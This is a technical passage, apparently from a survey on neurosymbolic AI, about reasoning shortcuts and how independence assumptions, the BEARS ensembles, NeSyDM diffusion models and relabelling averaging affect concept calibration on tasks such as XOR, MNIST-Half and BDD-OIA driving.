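The labels can be entangled too. In two BDD-OIA frames, pedestrians are crossing the road. In one, they are the only reason to stop, and the annotation marks them as present. In the other, the light is also red, and the annotation marks them as absent because the car is stopping for the light. A network that reproduces these labels perfectly learns "a pedestrian and no red light" under the name "pedestrian". An ambulance that reused this concept when driving through red lights would not stop for people crossing there.

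## Models that admit they cannot tell two concepts apart

Enforcing separation usually takes extra information, such as concept labels. A less demanding goal is a model whose confidence shows which concepts the data do not determine. If a driving model can't tell pedestrians from red lights, it could give each a probability of 0.5 and still stop. A person who sees those probabilities can tell not to rely on either concept, but would get no such warning if the model were 99% confident that it saw a red light. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* calls such a model *aware* of its shortcuts. The model should give accurate answers but be confident only about concepts that the data determine.

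Most neurosymbolic predictors can't behave this way, because they predict each concept independently of the others.

### Independent predictions and separated concepts

*Conditional independence* means that, for a given image x, the probability of a concept vector is a product:

p(C | x) = p(C₁ | x) · p(C₂ | x) · … · p(C_k | x).

This restricts how the predictions for one image combine. Disentanglement also restricts what each prediction responds to.

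A network that sees the whole image can make independent predictions without being disentangled. Predictions can also be disentangled without being independent. Suppose two networks read handwritten digits one at a time. One reads them correctly, the other swaps 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides which network reads both digits in a pair. The first digit is then predicted to be 1 half the time, whatever the second image shows, and the same holds for the second digit, so the concepts are disentangled. But the two predictions are not independent, because they are either both right or both wrong.

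Strictly, the coin-toss model also violates the factorisation that defines disentanglement, although each of its two networks satisfies it. A model that leaves a swap like this one unresolved therefore separates the concepts only in the weaker sense that each concept, taken alone, does not depend on the other concept's digit.

### Two digits that differ

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, study a task with two images, each a 0 or a 1. The model must say whether the digits differ, a function called XOR. This is two-bit parity, so a shared network has one shortcut, which is to swap 0 and 1. The table gives the probabilities for an image of 1 followed by an image of 0.

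| Concepts | Answer they imply | Aware model | Independent model, 0.5 per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | same | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | different | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | different | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | same | 0 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the correct answer | | 1 | 0.5 |

Both models are equally unsure about each digit, but only the aware one gets the answer right. If an independent model gives the two digits probabilities p and q of being 1, its probability for "different" is

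p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q,

which equals 1 only if one of the two is 1 and the other is 0. Training on the answers therefore pushes the model towards certainty, although the data don't favour either reading. In 20 runs, van Krieken and colleagues' independent model always learned the answers, but it learned the swap in 11 of them.

They then trained a network with one output for each of the four pairs, using the loss

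L = −(1/|C_y|) Σ_{c ∈ C_y} log p(c | x),

where C_y is the set of concept vectors that imply the correct answer y. This loss is lowest when the probability is spread evenly over C_y. The network learned to give (0, 1) and (1, 0) about 0.5 each when the digits differed. With the same loss, an independent model gave every digit a probability of 0.5 and answered at chance level.

### When independence rules out awareness

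The general result uses the *confusion set* of a true concept vector, which contains every vector that the correct map or one of the shortcuts produces from it. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that an independent model can spread its probability over exactly this set only if some concepts have fixed values, the rest take every possible combination of values, and the fixed values alone determine the answer.

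The reason is that an independent model multiplies the probabilities of its concepts. If it allows both values of C₁ and both values of C₂, it must give some probability to all four pairs. For a car facing only a pedestrian, the maps that fit the stopping rule produce (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). An independent model that allows all three must also allow (0, 0), which means "go". If it gave each concept a probability of 0.5, it would stop with a probability of only 0.75.

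The condition does hold if the rule ignores a concept, because the model can be unsure about that concept without making its predictions worse. If the model must be able to represent every possible weighting of the shortcuts, the condition is stricter, and each confusion set must contain either one vector or two vectors that differ in a single concept.

Assuming that concepts are independent can also cause problems without shortcuts. If a lorry hides a traffic light that must be either red or green, a model that gives each colour an independent probability of 0.5 assigns a probability of 0.25 to the light being both.

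### The traffic-light dispute

A 2024 analysis by van Krieken's group found that independent models tend to become certain of one valid solution for no good reason. In response, Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) argue in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* that independence does not cause this.

Their experiment uses a traffic light with a red and a green lamp, at most one of which may be on. A handwritten 1 stands for a lamp that is on, and a 0 for one that is off. The model learns only from whether each of 3,200 pairs obeys the rule. They compared two designs:

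- One network reads both images and divides its probability among the four pairs. For every pair that obeyed the rule, it favoured the same output, whichever lamp was on. A theorem by Zombori and colleagues predicts this for a simple network: if two outputs are equally acceptable, each training step increases the lead of the one that is ahead.
- Two networks read one lamp each, and their predictions are independent. They learned to recognise all four pairs, without a label for either lamp.

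When the researchers removed the pairs that broke the rule, the two independent networks predicted "both off" for every input. According to Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires, the 2024 analysis had also left out such negative examples, and this caused the bias. They add that DeepProbLog extends a Turing-complete language, so its programs can build any distribution out of independent choices. They accept that reasoning shortcuts are a complication, but deny that independence is one.

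van Krieken and colleagues reply that this task has no shortcuts for networks that read one lamp each. Only two 1s break the rule, so those examples determine how the networks read a 1, and the mixed pairs then determine how they read a 0. There is nothing left to be uncertain about. They agree that a program can express any distribution, but only with extra random variables, such as a coin that decides whether two names are swapped. Benchmark programs don't normally include these.

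The two sides disagree about which kind of task matters, not about each other's results. Assuming independence did no harm when the answers determined the concepts, but otherwise it prevented shortcut awareness. All eight benchmark tasks that Takemura and colleagues checked had shortcuts, but those tasks came from a suite designed to have them, so they can't show how common shortcuts are elsewhere.

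The traffic-light comparison also changes two things at once. The network that failed did not treat the lamps as independent, but it also read them together rather than separately. A third design in van Krieken and colleagues' tests helps distinguish these explanations. Their *autoregressive* model predicts the first digit and uses it to predict the second, so its predictions can depend on each other, but it reads each digit largely on its own.

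The table gives concept accuracy and *calibration error*, both in percent. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, computed over groups of predictions with similar confidence. All five models got at least 99.7% of the answers right.

| Model and loss | Lamps: concepts | Lamps: calibration error | XOR: concepts | XOR: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
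| Independent, usual loss | 99.9 | 0.2 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Four outputs, usual loss | 69.3 | 29.7 | 53.6 | 45.0 |
| Autoregressive, usual loss | 99.9 | 0.1 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Four outputs, even-spread loss | 75.7 | 0.8 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| Autoregressive, even-spread loss | 88.8 | 15.0 | 51.0 | 10.2 |

The autoregressive model read the lamps as accurately as the independent one, so independence wasn't necessary for success. When the researchers gave its classifier both full digits, it became overconfident in a single valid pair, as the four-output network had. The two-network design therefore more likely worked because of separation than because of independence.

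No combination was best on both tasks. The even-spread loss made the autoregressive model much better calibrated on XOR but lowered its concept accuracy on the lamps by 11 points. The loss treats the three permitted lamp pairs as equally likely, even though the data is sufficient to distinguish them. A designer would need to know whether a task has shortcuts before choosing the loss.

### An ensemble trained to disagree

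BEARS gets around the limits of independence by averaging several independent models. It trains them one after another, and the t-th model maximises

log p_t(y | x; K) + γ₁ · KL(p_t(C | x) ‖ p̄_t(C | x)) + γ₂ · H(p_t(C | x)),

where K stands for the rules and p̄_t is the average concept distribution of the first t models. The first term rewards correct answers, the second rewards concepts that differ from the average, and the third rewards uncertainty within the model itself. If every model answers correctly, they can disagree only where the rules and the data allow it. On XOR, one correct and one swapped model would average to 0.5 for each valid pair, and the answer would still be certain.

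In theory, a large enough ensemble of perfect models is as uncertain as it can be while still answering correctly. This could take as many models as there are maps that fit the data, a number with about 900 digits for the BDD-OIA driving task. In practice, the researchers used 20 models for driving and five for the other tasks.

One test was MNIST-Half, which has only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These determine 0 and 1, but the network can mistake 2, 3 and 4 for 3, 2 and 3, or for 4, 1 and 2, and still get every sum right. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* reports the following calibration errors for the concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

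| Method | Training sums | New sums |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| With an ordinary ensemble | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| With BEARS | 0.37 | 0.38 |

Training also encourages the ordinary ensemble's models to differ, but without taking the rules into account. BEARS was confident about only one output, "0". The sums determine how to read a 1, but one of the shortcuts also reads 3 as 1, so it is appropriate that BEARS was not confident about the output "1".

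On BDD-OIA, the calibration error fell from 0.84 to 0.58 for all concepts jointly, and from 0.75 to 0.14 for those about moving forward and stopping. The main drawback is training time, which grows with the number of models. On MNIST-Half, the fifth model took nearly seven times as long per batch as plain DeepProbLog. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ also need careful tuning. If they are too low, the models tend to settle on the same shortcut, and if they are too high, the answers can become less accurate.

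### Filling in the concepts step by step

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* introduces NeSyDM, a single model that can represent dependence between concepts. It starts with every concept hidden and reveals them over several steps. At each step, the network predicts the hidden concepts from the image and the concepts it has already revealed. On XOR, it could reveal the first digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability, then choose the second digit so that the pair gives the right answer. The predictions within a step are independent, which keeps the computation manageable, but the sequence as a whole can represent dependence.

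Training needs no concept labels. The model draws a concept vector that fits the known answer, hides part of it, and learns to restore the hidden part. Two other training terms reward correct answers and spreading probability over many concept vectors. At test time, the model draws several vectors, applies the rules to each, and returns the most common answer.

One version of the third term spreads probability over all concept vectors, and the other spreads it only over those that fit the answer. The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs on MNIST-Half and on MNIST-EvenOdd, whose 16 digit pairs don't determine the value of any digit. "New sums" is answer accuracy on pairs missing from training.

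| Model | Half: concepts | Half: calibration error | Half: new sums | EvenOdd: concepts | EvenOdd: calibration error | EvenOdd: new sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 42.8 | 69.4 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 81.0 | 7.3 |
| BEARS with DeepProbLog | 43.3 | 36.8 | 6.3 | 0.5 | 28.8 | 1.6 |
| NeSyDM, all vectors | 79.4 | 37.9 | 10.9 | 0.4 | 20.9 | 0.0 |
| NeSyDM, fitting vectors | 71.2 | 4.6 | 28.3 | 20.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

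BEARS roughly halved the calibration error on MNIST-Half and cut it by more than half on MNIST-EvenOdd, but hardly changed concept accuracy. The second version of NeSyDM was far better calibrated on both tasks. Its concepts were also more accurate, but this advantage may not carry over to other tasks, because the training answers fit the shortcuts as well as the correct reading. On MNIST-EvenOdd, it still got almost every new sum wrong. A user could tell from its low confidence that the digits were unreliable, but not what the correct digits were.

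NeSyDM also shows that a model can handle large problems without assuming independence. In one task, the network must infer a weight for each square of a 30-by-30 map from an image, and the model must find the route with the lowest total weight. NeSyDM found a correct route 97.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the best earlier method that also gave squares discrete weights. But it needs either rules that compile into a compact circuit or an answer that splits into parts, such as the squares on a route.

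### Good calibration from a model that has learned nothing

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, propose a method that needs neither an ensemble nor a diffusion model. They take the set R of all one-to-one relabellings of the concepts that never change the answer, then average a trained model's output over them:

p̄(c | x) = (1/|R|) Σ_{r ∈ R} p(r⁻¹(c) | x).

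On XOR, this averages the model's output with its swapped version. The probabilities of the answers stay exactly the same.

The researchers tested averaging on single digits from 0 to 5, with labels that give only the group: 0, 1–2 or 3–5. It cut the calibration error on the ambiguous digits from 0.588 to 0.013. BEARS reached 0.102, and NeSyDM reached 0.021 after ten times as much training. However, the researchers gave their method the correct relabellings. The method also can't detect shortcuts that merge concepts. Both shortcuts in MNIST-Half merge concepts, so there would be nothing to average over and the model would stay overconfident.

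Their XOR experiment also shows that low calibration error is evidence of awareness only when the answers are accurate too. An independent model trained with the even-spread loss had a calibration error of 0.016, almost the same as the averaging method's 0.013, and it was as uncertain as possible about every digit. But it got only 50.1% of the answers right. If the two values are equally common, a model that always outputs 0.5 is well calibrated without having learned anything.

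### Choosing which labels to ask for

Uncertainty can also make concept labels go further, by showing which examples to label. This is a form of *active learning*, in which a model's predictions determine what a person labels next. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* tests it on a Kandinsky task with objects of three shapes and three colours. The researchers first labelled ten red squares, which was enough for DeepProbLog to learn the answers through a shortcut. In each later round, they revealed the shape s and colour c of the ten objects with the highest entropy,

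H(s, c | x) = −Σ p(s, c | x) log p(s, c | x).

With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 queries. Plain DeepProbLog levelled off at around 75%, no better than choosing objects to label at random. An overconfident model has low entropy even where its concepts are wrong, so its entropy is a poor guide to which labels would help.

The experiment doesn't show how many labels querying by uncertainty saves, because the other two methods never reached 90%. There may also be simpler ways to choose which examples to label, since the task has only nine kinds of object and, on a similar task, prototypes needed just one labelled example of each. Querying by uncertainty should be more useful when nobody can list the kinds in advance.

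### Explanations, proofs and new rules

Awareness most directly improves a model's explanations. A model that represents its uncertainty between the two causes can report "a red light or a pedestrian", which is true, while an overconfident model might report a red light that isn't there. But the model has to report the two concepts jointly, because separate probabilities of 50% for each would also fit a scene that may contain neither.

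The benefit for verification is still theoretical. An engineer could count a pedestrian as possible whenever any model in an ensemble detects one, then prove that the car stops in all such cases. The proof would cover every real pedestrian only if at least one model detected each of them. Training doesn't guarantee this, and 20 models are a tiny sample of the maps that fit the driving data.

Reusing such a model's concept extractor becomes safer but not necessarily useful. Suppose an ambulance's extractor assigns a probability of 0.5 to both "red light" and "pedestrian" whenever it sees either. If the ambulance stops whenever a pedestrian is that likely, it will stop for people, but also at every red light, even though its emergency rule was meant to let it pass red lights. It needs concept labels, or some other new information, to tell the two apart.

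Agreement within an ensemble does not prove that a concept is right, either. Models trained only on pedestrians in daylight might all miss the same pedestrian at night.
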